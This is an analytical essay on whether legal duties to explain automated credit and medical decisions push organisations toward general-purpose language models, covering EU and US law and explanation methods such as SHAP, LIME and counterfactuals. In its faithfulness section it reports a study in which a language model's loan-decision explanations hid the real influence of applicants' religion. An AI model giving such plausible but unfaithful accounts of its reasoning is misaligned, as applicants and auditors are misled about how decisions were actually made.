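# When explainability requirements push toward more capable and riskier AI systems

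## The argument and the ideas it depends on

Banks, employers and hospitals use machine-learning models to make or guide decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan or refer a patient. Many of these models give no reason for their answers. Legislators and regulators have responded with explanation duties, legal requirements to tell someone how or why an automated system reached a decision. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) notes that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in the United States requires lenders to give a specific reason when they refuse credit. India's central bank requires lenders to put the main reasons for a rejection in writing, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

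Most people expect such duties to make automated decisions safer. There is an argument that they can do the opposite, by changing which model an organisation chooses. Take a lender that scores loan applications with a small statistical model, and a clinic that sorts photographs of skin lesions with an image classifier. Suppose both come under a duty to give reasons. The argument then goes:

1. The rule demands reasons in words.
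2. A narrow model, built for one task, produces a score or a label and no words.
3. The practical way to make the deciding model explain itself is to build it on a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, which can write.
4. The general-purpose model brings abilities that the task never needed.
5. Those abilities add more risk than the explanation removes.

No single publication appears to make the whole argument. Its parts come from separate literatures on consumer law, explainable AI, medical imaging and the risks of general-purpose models. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (Cheng, Wang and Ghose, 2026) comes closest to linking a legal duty to explain decisions with the use of a general-purpose model. It cites the American duty to give reasons for loan denials and objects that the usual numerical explanations do not form a narrative. Cheng, Wang and Ghose then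 train Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose language model with about four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), to decide mortgage applications and write the reasons. It was nearly as accurate as a strong narrow model. But the system is a research prototype, the paper is about customer trust at least as much as law, and it does not show a lender dropping a narrow model because of a statute.

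Similarly, in medicine, *VL-MedGuide* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a vision-language model, which learns from images and text together, to address the poor interpretability of skin-disease classifiers that use only images.

The general idea that a rule can have effects beyond its target is better developed. An article in Fast Company Middle East describes a game-theoretic model that the article's author built with Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari. In the model, one company develops a general-purpose AI and another adapts it, and a safety requirement on either company can change what the other does. However, the model concerns investment in safety and does not cover explanations.

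### Narrow and general-purpose models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines narrow AI as a model or system designed for one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or classifying animal species. General-purpose AI can perform a variety of tasks. The lender's scoring model is strictly narrow because it takes a row of figures and can only return a probability of default.

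The boundary is less clear than the definitions suggest. The same report counts AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose, even though it predicts the structures of biological molecules rather than producing text, because researchers can adapt such models to many tasks in biology.

Fine-tuning, meaning further training on one job, also blurs the line between single-task tools and general models. A language model that a lender has fine-tuned on mortgage files looks like a single-task tool to its users there. But Cheng and colleagues froze the original parameters of Qwen3-4B and trained only small add-on components, so the general model is still intact. Their evaluation covers mortgage decisions and explanations, and doesn't show how much of the model's other ability is still easy to use.

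### Opacity and the ways around it

A model is opaque when people cannot follow its route from input to output. Herrera (2025), in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, takes up a distinction between two sources of opacity. One is the training process, where messy data preparation and undocumented choices create opacity that better practice can often reduce. The other is the way a neural network encodes what it has learned in its parameters, and Herrera treats opacity from this source as irreducible. Good records help people understand the training process, but an applicant cannot learn from them why the model put her risk at 70 percent.

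A narrow model can be interpretable, meaning simple enough that its own workings serve as the explanation. In a points system, for example, each item on the application adds or subtracts a known amount, so the lender can see which items raised or lowered the score. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued since 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use models of this kind. As *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) recounts, Rudin holds that they can generally match opaque models in accuracy, given extra work and enough subject expertise. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), however, found that its interpretable model performed worse, with an AUC of 0.900 against 0.917 for the opaque one. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative case. Many lenders could accept a loss of this size.

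An organisation that wants to keep its opaque model can add a post hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after the decision. LIME, a common method, runs the model on many slightly altered versions of the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Its weights show which features mattered for inputs close to this case. SHAP, another common method, divides the prediction among the features using a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. Both methods return numbers, which someone still has to turn into a letter.

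A deeper worry, which *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* points out, is that such a method gives one way the model might work, which may not be the way it does work. Rudin made this objection to a 2016 analysis of COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The analysts' substitute model reproduced the scores and was racially biased, but that could not show that COMPAS reached its scores the same way.

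A self-explanation comes from the same model that made the decision. A language model can produce one on request as a free-text explanation, written in ordinary sentences rather than chosen from a fixed list. This appeals to clinics, which have to talk to patients. *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) credits language models with bridging technical and non-technical understanding.

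Self-explanation is different from having a language model write up a decision that another model made. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) gives an example of the second arrangement, in which a separate credit model put an applicant's risk at 70 percent, above the 25 percent limit for approval. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose language model, had no part in the decision but wrote the denial letter, which named the length of the loan as the main reason and suggested asking for a term closer to 18 months. If this arrangement works well enough, a lender can provide written explanations while keeping its narrow credit model.

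Moving the decision itself to a language model does not remove opacity and probably increases it. *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (Sarkar, 2022) argues that people can absorb only so much, so explanations have a maximum useful length and must leave out more as models grow. Practitioners interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reported that their usual explanation methods become infeasible on large language models. The lender in the argument therefore ends up with a model that writes fluently about its decisions but whose workings are harder to inspect than before.

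### Plausible reasons and faithful ones

An explanation is plausible if it convinces a human reader and faithful if it reflects what determined the model's output. It can have either quality without the other. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) conclude that language models' self-explanations are highly plausible but that their faithfulness is questionable.

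Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk*, turn faithfulness into a quantity. For a question $x$ they list the concepts it contains, such as a job candidate's age or gender. They then estimate two things for each concept. The causal effect, CE, is how far the model's distribution of answers shifts when the concept changes and everything else stays fixed. The explanation-implied effect, EE, is how often the model's explanations present the concept as a reason. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two across all the concepts:

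$$\mathcal{F}(x)=\mathrm{PCC}\big(\mathbf{CE}(x,\mathbf{C}),\,\mathbf{EE}(x,\mathbf{C})\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{C}$ is the set of concepts and PCC is the Pearson correlation coefficient, which ranges from −1 to 1. A model scores high if its explanations tend to cite the concepts that affect its output and leave out those that don't.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, describe a case like the lender's. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 two versions of a loan application with identical finances, one of which had an extra sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one version because it considered the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem, according to its reasoning, but approved the other because it judged that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation gave religion as a reason.

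A flipped decision in one pair could be chance, since a language model's outputs vary from run to run. But across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision flipped.

The explanation was truthful about the applicant's ratio, in Herrera's sense that it agreed with the facts in the file. It was still unfaithful, because it did not give the actual basis for the rejection. An applicant who believed it would pay down debt, and an auditor who read it would see ordinary caution about lending.

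This distinction matters for explanation duties because readers can judge an explanation's plausibility, but not its faithfulness, by reading it. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warns that demand for user-friendly explanations may raise plausibility at the expense of faithfulness. A legal duty to write in plain language could easily add to that demand.

### Size, generality and danger

Generality, size and danger are different properties, but the argument tends to move from one to the next as if they were the same. Generality is the range of tasks a model can do. Size is its number of parameters. Danger is the harm it is likely to cause where it is deployed, which depends heavily on what the model has access to and who can reach it.

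Even if a duty to explain pushes the lender towards a general model, that model need not be one of the most capable in existence. Small general models are common. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, used a language model with 2.7 billion parameters to write up credit decisions, and chose it because it runs on the same ordinary hardware as the scoring system. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SkinCLIP-VL*, adapted a lightweight vision-language model to diagnose skin cancer. Larger models also don't always make better decisions. In the mortgage experiment of Cheng and colleagues, the tuned four-billion-parameter model beat GPT-5, which is far larger but had no special training for the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from later stages of training and from extra computing when the model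 is used, and less from size alone.

Narrow systems can cause serious harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) classes self-driving cars as narrow, and a car can kill people. Biological AI tools are a less clear example. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a summary of the expert report, states that 23 percent of high-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse. Those tools are specialised, but some may count as general-purpose under the expert report's own broad definition.

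The lender's scoring model is also a hazard, though a less obvious one, because it can wrongly refuse thousands of people. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025) observes that simple decision tools and the most advanced models differ greatly in how they may fail or be misused. Replacing one with the other exchanges some risks for others, and could raise or lower the total risk.

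### What would confirm or refute each step

Statutes, regulators' guidance and court rulings determine whether a rule requires an explanation in words. The pressure to use a language model is weak if a short list of standard phrases satisfies the regulator, and stronger if courts want a narrative about the individual case. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) reads the European right to explanation broadly, as covering legal justification as well as technical explanation, which would require more than a list of factors.

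A narrow model produces no words almost by definition, so it is more useful to test whether text added from outside the model, such as a fixed sentence for each factor that lowered a score, meets the legal standard and makes sense to the person who receives it.

The claim that a general-purpose model is the practical route needs two kinds of evidence. The first is engineering evidence that compares interpretable models, narrow models with added explanations, and language models that make the decisions themselves, all on the same cases. Some existing engineering evidence counts against the claim. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) finds that in credit risk, language models do best when they describe rankings computed by another method. They make mistakes in that role too. Pratama and Tseng audited one model used this way, and it described three factors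 as raising an applicant's risk when the figures it had received showed them lowering it.

The other kind of evidence, which is much scarcer, is about behaviour. It would show what lenders and clinics bought after a duty to explain took effect, and why. Such a duty could even have the opposite effect, as *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) suggests that a need for explainability may make simpler models more attractive.

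To find out whether a deployed system has abilities its job doesn't require, someone has to test it on tasks outside that job, with its fine-tuning and restrictions in place. A mortgage model that can still write malicious code for anyone who asks would support the claim that unneeded abilities accompany the needed ones. The claim fails for a particular system if the restrictions hold under determined attempts to get round them, or if the organisation has trained a small model that keeps only the one skill.

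The comparison of risks is the hardest to settle. The relevant quantity is marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the risk a deployment adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. A criminal who can already use a public chatbot gains little from the lender's copy of a similar model, but a model with access to customer records may create a new opening. This added risk has to be weighed against the harm that explanations prevent, such as wrongful refusals that applicants overturn, and that benefit shrinks if the explanations are unfaithful. The balance may also depend on whom the duty binds. The forum post *Require AGI to be explainable* proposes an explainability requirement as a promising way to reduce the risk from rogue AI and as an alternative to a pause in AI development. That duty would fall on the developers of the most advanced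 systems, who have no narrow model to give up for a more capable one.

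## What the laws require an explanation to contain

The argument begins with the claim that the law demands reasons in words. The main rules in the European Union and the United States mostly require an explanation to be in plain language and faithful to the decision that the organisation actually made, but none of them requires the model that made the decision to write the explanation.

| Rule | Applies from | Plain language? | Faithful to the decision? | Deciding model must write it? |
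|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | 2018 | Yes | Yes, under a 2025 ruling | No |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | 20 November 2026 | Yes | Implied | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | August 2026, with some doubt | Yes | Implied | No |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Long in force | Short, specific reasons | Yes | No |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | Yes | Yes, in the draft rules | No |
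| California's automated-decision rules | 1 January 2027 | Yes | Must describe how the system produced its output | No |

All six laws place the duty to explain on an organisation, which can use a clerk, a template or a separate program to produce the explanation. This supports the first step of the argument but weakens the third, which depends on the explanation coming from the model that made the decision.

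### The European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's consent. In the contract and consent cases, the company must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and Article 12 requires the company to provide it in clear and plain language.

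The GDPR mentions an explanation of a decision only in recital 71, in its preamble. Górski describes a split among scholars over whether the binding articles contain a full right to an explanation or only a limited right to information. National courts often took the narrower view. For example, an Amsterdam appeal court required a company to disclose only the weights its system gave to each factor across all cases, not the reasons for the individual result.

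Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) have since widened the duty. The first, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that supplies credit scores to lenders. The court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so the duty applies to the company that holds the scoring model. If only the lender's refusal had counted as the decision, the agency would have owed the applicant nothing under Article 22, and the lender might have known little about how the score was produced.

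The second ruling, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerns what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator refused a woman identified as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had been weighted equally. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, this information indicated very good credit, which contradicted the assessment that led to the refusal.

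An expert whom the Austrian court appointed wanted the company to hand over much more:

- the personal data it had used about CK,
- the mathematical formula behind the score,
- the value it had given her on each factor,
- the intervals within which different data earn the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this.

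The CJEU, by contrast, held that people have a genuine right to an explanation, which must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to reach the result. A complex formula, such as an algorithm, does not satisfy this requirement. Neither does a detailed description of every step, because the person needs something concise that she can understand. The explanation is required even when the system is complex. The court suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell the person the extent to which different data about her would have led to a different result.

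That suggestion describes a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what change in the input would have changed the decision. A lender can compute one by rerunning the application through its existing scoring model with a higher income or a smaller loan, then insert the result into a template sentence. So the most authoritative reading of European law points to a method that doesn't require the model to have any language ability. But the court left the Austrian judges to decide whether such a statement would suffice for CK.

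The ruling requires Dun & Bradstreet to explain faithfully how it arrived at the profile that led to the refusal, so a clear account of some other calculation would not comply. But CK has limited means of checking the explanation. If the company objects that the details are trade secrets or include other people's data, it must show them to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much she may see. The CJEU ruled out an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever trade secrets were at stake.

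Since 20 November 2026, Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive has given consumers the right to a clear and comprehensible explanation of how a lender assessed their creditworthiness. The right applies whenever the assessment "involves" automated processing, so a lender cannot avoid it by having an employee sign off the score. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, and its significance and effects on the decision. Górski finds the trigger much clearer than the GDPR's, but thinks the required content is still vague. "Logic" could mean anything from the fact that the lender used AI to a full set of formulas.

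Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, gives people a further right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring and hiring, and it does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive applies instead. It also excludes most diagnostic software, because medical devices are normally high-risk under a separate list, Annex I. A clinic's skin-lesion classifier would therefore fall outside Article 86.

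It is uncertain when the right in Article 86 takes effect. The article was due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk obligations to December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement does not appear to cover Article 86, because those obligations are in Chapter III and the article is in Chapter IX, among the remedies. However, the right depends on a system counting as high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems are also in Chapter III. A company could argue that nobody can use the right until those rules apply.

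### The United States

For decades, American credit law has required lenders to give reasons for decisions against applicants, but the reasons can be brief. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to state the principal reasons, and saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Its official commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Lenders therefore use reason codes, which are standard phrases naming the factors that lowered a person's score, such as "length of employment". The reasons must be accurate, and when a scoring system makes the decision, they must come from factors that the system actually scored.

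The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, applied these requirements to AI in two circulars. Circular 2022-03 concluded that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons. Circular 2023-03 added that ticking the nearest phrase on the bureau's sample form is not enough if the real reason is something else. The circulars are guidance, so the duty would remain under the Act and Regulation B even if the bureau withdrew them. The bureau's April 2026 changes to Regulation B came from a proposal that covered discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose lending programmes, but not the notice of reasons.

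The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), signed in May, covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about credit, work, housing, education and several other matters. When such a decision goes against someone, the organisation using the system must write to them within thirty days, describing in plain language the decision and the system's role in it. The Act does not itself require the letter to give reasons, and leaves the details to rules that the state's attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027.

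The first draft of those rules, the August version of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), requires the letter to give the principal reasons specifically and accurately. As under Regulation B, citing internal policies is not enough. If the organisation relied on a score, the letter must disclose the score and the data behind it. For example, a letter might tell a tenant that she has to pay a larger deposit because her rental history and credit score gave her a property-damage risk of 82 out of 100.

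An organisation that cannot accurately explain the principal reasons does not comply. *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI assisted hiring and employment decisions*, an analysis by the law firm Fisher Phillips, concludes that employers in the state cannot use a tool for employment decisions if its vendor cannot produce the reasons behind an individual result. This gives employers good reason to avoid opaque models, but it does not favour language models over simple ones. The draft requires accurate reasons, and a points system can supply those more easily than a model whose stated reasons may not match its workings.

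The letters can be short. In one of the department's samples, a school tells a student that the principal reasons for a partial scholarship are her income, her bank statements and her grades. In another, a housing charity gives an income above its $75,000 limit as a reason. Under the draft, "credit score and length of employment" is also specific enough, and a template could produce any of these explanations.

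Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, objected to reasons this thin in a comment on the rules, which Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises. An applicant who learns that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If she learns that the employer found four months of relevant experience against a required twelve, she can dispute the record, the requirement or the way the employer applied it. But Thornhill's more useful version needs only two numbers and a sentence, so a narrow model could produce it too.

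The department issued a revised draft on 6 October, which could change again before it becomes final. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) sets out the objections of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. The Chamber wanted a grace period of at least twelve months after publication of the final rules. It opposed a requirement to release individual scores on request, because outsiders might use them to reconstruct a company's model. It also wanted an exemption for tools that only apply cut-offs set by people, which would favour the simplest systems. Enforcement may be lenient at first, because only the attorney general can enforce these duties and, until 2030, most organisations will get sixty days to correct a violation where correction is possible.

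California's rules start on the same day but cover fewer systems. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they apply only where a system substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't cover a system if a human reviewer knows how to interpret its output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Where the rules apply, a person can find out how the system processed her information, including the system's parameters and the specific output, and how the business used that output. The business must generally also let her opt out of the automated decision or appeal to someone who can overturn it.

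A lender that wants to avoid the California duty therefore has a reason to train its staff, but little reason to buy a more fluent model. Staff review is a less reliable way to avoid the duty in Colorado. According to Crenshaw, the October draft presumes that a system influenced a decision if a reviewer saw the system's output and the decision was consistent with it, although the organisation can rebut this with evidence of an independent review.

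The clinic owes its patients little explanation under Colorado's Act, as under the AI Act. The Colorado General Assembly exempted medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration oversees. Health-care providers covered by federal health privacy law mostly need only give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, with exceptions for decisions about jobs and financial assistance. So for diagnosis, the demand for models that can write probably comes more from doctors, patients and researchers than from such explanation duties.

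### Who may write the explanation

These rules neither forbid nor require a self-explanation. Under the European guidelines that the CJEU relied on, the company should find simple ways to convey the rationale for a decision or the criteria behind it. The Consumer Credit Directive goes further and presents the right to an explanation as part of a right to human intervention by the lender. That description fits well when an employee reads a scoring model's output and explains it to the applicant, but poorly when a language model makes the decision and explains it without any employee involved.

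Colorado's Act comes close to directly addressing the use of a separate system to write explanations. Its definition of automated decision-making technology excludes tools that a person uses only to summarise, translate, draft or present information for human review, and its definition of a consequential decision excludes the communication of decisions. If a lender keeps its scoring model and has a language model draft its decision letters, the Act would therefore probably not cover the language model.

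Building the decision itself on a language model adds compliance work. The Colorado Department of Law gives the example of a company that builds a decision product on another developer's language model. Under the August draft, the company would have to obtain the original developer's documentation as far as possible and make it available to customers. A lender that buys the product would still have to explain each refusal accurately. These requirements do not rule out a general-purpose model, but they make it a strange choice for a lender that only wants to comply.

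The little evidence on what banks do is consistent with this. Górski, citing survey research and personal experience, reports that banks tend to choose simpler models that are accurate enough and that their own experts can interpret. The survey research predates the newest rules, so it cannot show how lenders are responding to them.

### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Górski thinks even an accurate technical explanation gives consumers too little. A lender could formally comply by sending an applicant the weights from LIME or SHAP, but she would learn nothing she could act on, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction". In earlier studies, lawyers and tax specialists found the output of such methods alien to the way they work with facts and arguments. Overall weights can also mislead an applicant, because a model may give income half the weight across all applicants even though credit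 history decided her case.

The alternative rests on a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone came to a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is the set of reasons that support it. A judge gives the parties the facts, the law and an argument that connects them. Nobody expects her to publish her emotional state or the firing of her neurons. A Polish judge who relies on an expert witness cannot justify the ruling simply by saying that the expert decided. Górski wants a bank to treat a credit score in the same way, as one piece of evidence for a decision that the bank itself must defend.

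On this account, a justification sets out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and connects them in an argument that both the applicant and a supervisor can follow. If an applicant's repayments would be too high, an explanation might list her existing debts and the size of the loan as the main factors. A justification might add four points, any of which she could then dispute: repayments would take 52 percent of her income, the bank's policy sets the limit at 40 percent, the limit exists because the bank may lend only to people who are likely to repay, and nothing in her file supports an exception.

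The comparison with judges has a weakness. A judge's written reasons constrain her, whatever her private motives, because a higher court can overturn her judgment if the reasons don't support it. A bank's justification can be sound for each applicant and still hide the cause of the refusals, as the debt ratio hid the effect of religion in the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues. Each refusal letter might survive review because the reviewer never sees that the model approved other applicants with identical debts.

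A justification alone could also fall short of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which requires the company to explain the procedure it actually applied. Górski's broad reading avoids that conflict by requiring both a justification and an explanation of the procedure. This makes sense, but the lender must then produce two things instead of one.

A duty to justify requires more language ability than a duty to explain. A calculation can produce a list of factors, but picking the contract terms that matter, relating them to the facts and answering an applicant's objection all require some understanding of both the file and the rules. Górski accepts that language models could in principle write justifications if they received the case data and the output of technical explanation methods. The worry is that these justifications would only seem convincing, since such models can reason badly and present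 false information as fact. Górski plans to address this with a layer of logical rules that captures expert knowledge of common credit cases. In this design, the language model writes about a scoring decision without needing to make it.

Lenders may also need to write less new text than it seems. A lending policy contains a limited number of grounds for refusal, so staff can draft the legal and contractual part of the justification once for each ground and change only the facts in each letter. They would still need to write individual explanations for unusual or contested cases.

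Górski assigns that task to a human operator, who has to present the technical results in a form that lets the applicant act. The obstacle is the cost of staff. If a lender refused 50,000 applicants a year and an employee spent twenty minutes on each letter, the work would take almost 17,000 hours, or about ten full-time staff. Many lenders would look for something cheaper, and a language model that drafts the letters from the file is an obvious candidate.

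However, the European rights to an explanation of an individual decision depend on a request, and probably only a fraction of refused applicants will make one. American lenders have to notify far more people but can use short standard phrases. None of these laws requires lenders to automatically send a full justification to everyone they refuse, which is what would really strain a human staff.

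## Explaining a narrow model while keeping it narrow

None of these laws requires the lender to replace its scoring model, so the lender can try to explain the model it already has. This is easy with a simple points system, but it gets harder as the model becomes more complex, and harder still when the input isn't a table of named facts.

### A worked scorecard

Take an invented scorecard that starts every applicant at 500 points and requires 620 for approval. It adds points for income, for debt ratio (the share of income that goes on repaying debts) and for the record of missed payments. One applicant scores as follows:

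| Factor | Points earned | Maximum | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| Income | 40 | 90 | 50 |
| Missed payments | 30 | 70 | 40 |

Her total is 500 + 20 + 40 + 30 = 590, so the lender refuses the loan. The shortfalls determine the reason codes and their order. She lost the most points on her debt ratio, then on her income, then on her missed payments. A short lookup table turns each factor into a standard phrase for the letter.

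The counterfactual explanation takes one more calculation. She needs 30 more points. Suppose the card gives 20 points for a debt ratio above 40 percent and 55 points for one between 25 and 40 percent. In the better band, her score would be 500 + 55 + 40 + 30 = 625, which is enough. The lender can tell her in the letter that she would have got the loan if repayments had taken between 25 and 40 percent of her income and everything else had stayed the same.

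This explanation is exact, because the points in the letter are the ones the lender added up to reach its decision. It uses no language model, and a clerk could check it by hand.

The lender still has to choose what to measure the shortfalls against. Suppose the average approved applicant earns 45 points for debt ratio, 75 for income and 60 for missed payments. Against that average, the shortfalls are 25, 35 and 30, so income now comes first and debt ratio last. Both lists are true, but they compare the applicant with different baselines. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) includes the baseline in a checklist of ten things that anyone making such a claim should report.

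The same arithmetic works for logistic regression, a standard statistical model in credit scoring. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, write it as

$$\log\left(\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)=\beta_0+\sum_{j}\beta_j x_{ij}$$

where $p_i$ is applicant $i$'s probability of default, $x_{ij}$ is her value on factor $j$, and $\beta_j$ is the weight the model gives that factor. Each product $\beta_j x_{ij}$ is one factor's contribution. The contributions and the constant $\beta_0$ add up to the model's output with nothing left over.

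### Shapley values, LIME and counterfactual search

Many lenders use models without such a simple sum. A boosted-tree model, for example, combines hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. Income may appear in many of the trees, and its effect in each can depend on the applicant's other details. The model is still narrow, but the lender needs a post hoc method to explain it.

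The game-theory rule behind SHAP gives each factor a Shapley value, which for factor $j$ is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all factors, $S$ is any group of them that leaves out $j$, and $v(S)$ is the model's average output when only the factors in $S$ are known. The bracket is the change in that average when factor $j$ is also known. The fraction weights each group so that $\phi_j$ is the average change over every order in which the factors could be revealed.

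Suppose a model's average default risk is 20 percent. An applicant's income alone raises the estimate to 30 percent, her debt ratio alone raises it to 40 percent, and the two together raise it to 70 percent. Income adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 20. Debt ratio adds 20 or 40, so its value is 30. The two values add up to 50, the gap between the average risk and hers.

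But the single figure for income doesn't show that income mattered three times as much once the model took the applicant's debts into account. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* argues that explanations need natural language because such numbers cannot express conditional relationships. The criticism of single numbers is fair, but the lender doesn't necessarily need a language model. A program can calculate how two factors interact and insert a fixed sentence such as "your income counted more heavily because of your existing debts".

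A second difficulty is that the software has to fill in the factors it treats as unknown, usually with values from other applicants. This can create unrealistic applicants, such as one with a tiny income and an enormous mortgage. The results therefore depend on the choice of background data. They also depend on the assumption that factors vary independently, as *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) points out.

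Shapley values can also describe the model correctly and still mislead the applicant. In Pratama and Tseng's credit model, a past default ranked sixteenth of seventeen inputs, although past defaults clearly affected the outcome. The model relied on the loan's grade, which already reflected them. A letter based on the values would cite the grade as the reason and leave out the default.

*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* raises a further objection, based on an experiment that trained five types of model on 10,000 credit scores generated from a known formula. SHAP gave different values for the models even though all of them had low error. In the formula, the share of available credit in use mattered slightly more than late payments, but two of the models reversed that order. This is a problem for anyone who wants to learn what makes a borrower risky. It matters less for an explanation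 duty, because the letter has to describe the model that made the decision. If two lenders' models weigh late payments differently, their letters should differ too.

LIME, which fits a simple model to the opaque model's behaviour near one case, has a more basic weakness. It alters the input at random, so two runs on the same applicant can produce different reasons. The reasons also depend on how wide an area around the applicant's case LIME covers. Pratama and Tseng compared LIME's and SHAP's overall rankings of the factors in the same credit model. The two methods shared eight of their top ten factors but only one of their top three. Owning a home ranked first under LIME and eleventh under SHAP. A lender that has to state its principal reasons could therefore give different ones depending on which software it installed.

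A dishonest lender can use SHAP and LIME to hide discrimination. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) reviews research in which both methods produced innocent-looking explanations for discriminatory models. This works because both methods test the model on artificial inputs. A lender can build a model that detects these inputs and produces fair outputs for them, but discriminates against real applicants. An auditor therefore needs the lender's actual decisions as well as its SHAP values.

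Counterfactual search looks for the smallest change to the input that would reverse the decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed it in 2017 to explain automated decisions, and it produces the kind of statement the CJEU suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Formally, the search minimises the distance $d(x,x')$ between the applicant's file $x$ and an altered file $x'$ that the model would approve. It only requires running the model, so it works however opaque the model is.

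It is difficult to decide what counts as a small change. On the scorecard, the applicant could close the gap by earning 50 points for debt ratio, 70 for income or 60 for missed payments. To choose among these, the lender has to decide how much extra income is equivalent to one fewer missed payment, which it cannot determine from the data. Some changes are also useless as advice, since she cannot undo a missed payment. Others affect more than one factor. A pay rise would improve both her income and her debt ratio, so a search that changes one factor at a time would set her income target too high.

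The search may also produce different advice each time it runs, because common tools start from random points. And a counterfactual doesn't list everything that counted against her. A letter that mentions only the debt ratio would give her no reason to check whether the missed payments on her file are hers. Sending both the reason codes and a counterfactual would solve this with almost no extra effort.

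### How the methods score against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul tried to compare such methods with what the AI Act requires. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, including whether a method names only factors that mattered and whether similar cases get similar explanations. They then weighted the ratings by what each article of the Act demands. On their reading, an explanation under Article 86 must be faithful, stable and short, and must resist manipulation to some extent. Their formula gives these results for the three types of method above, with DiCE, a widely used tool, representing counterfactual search:

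| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

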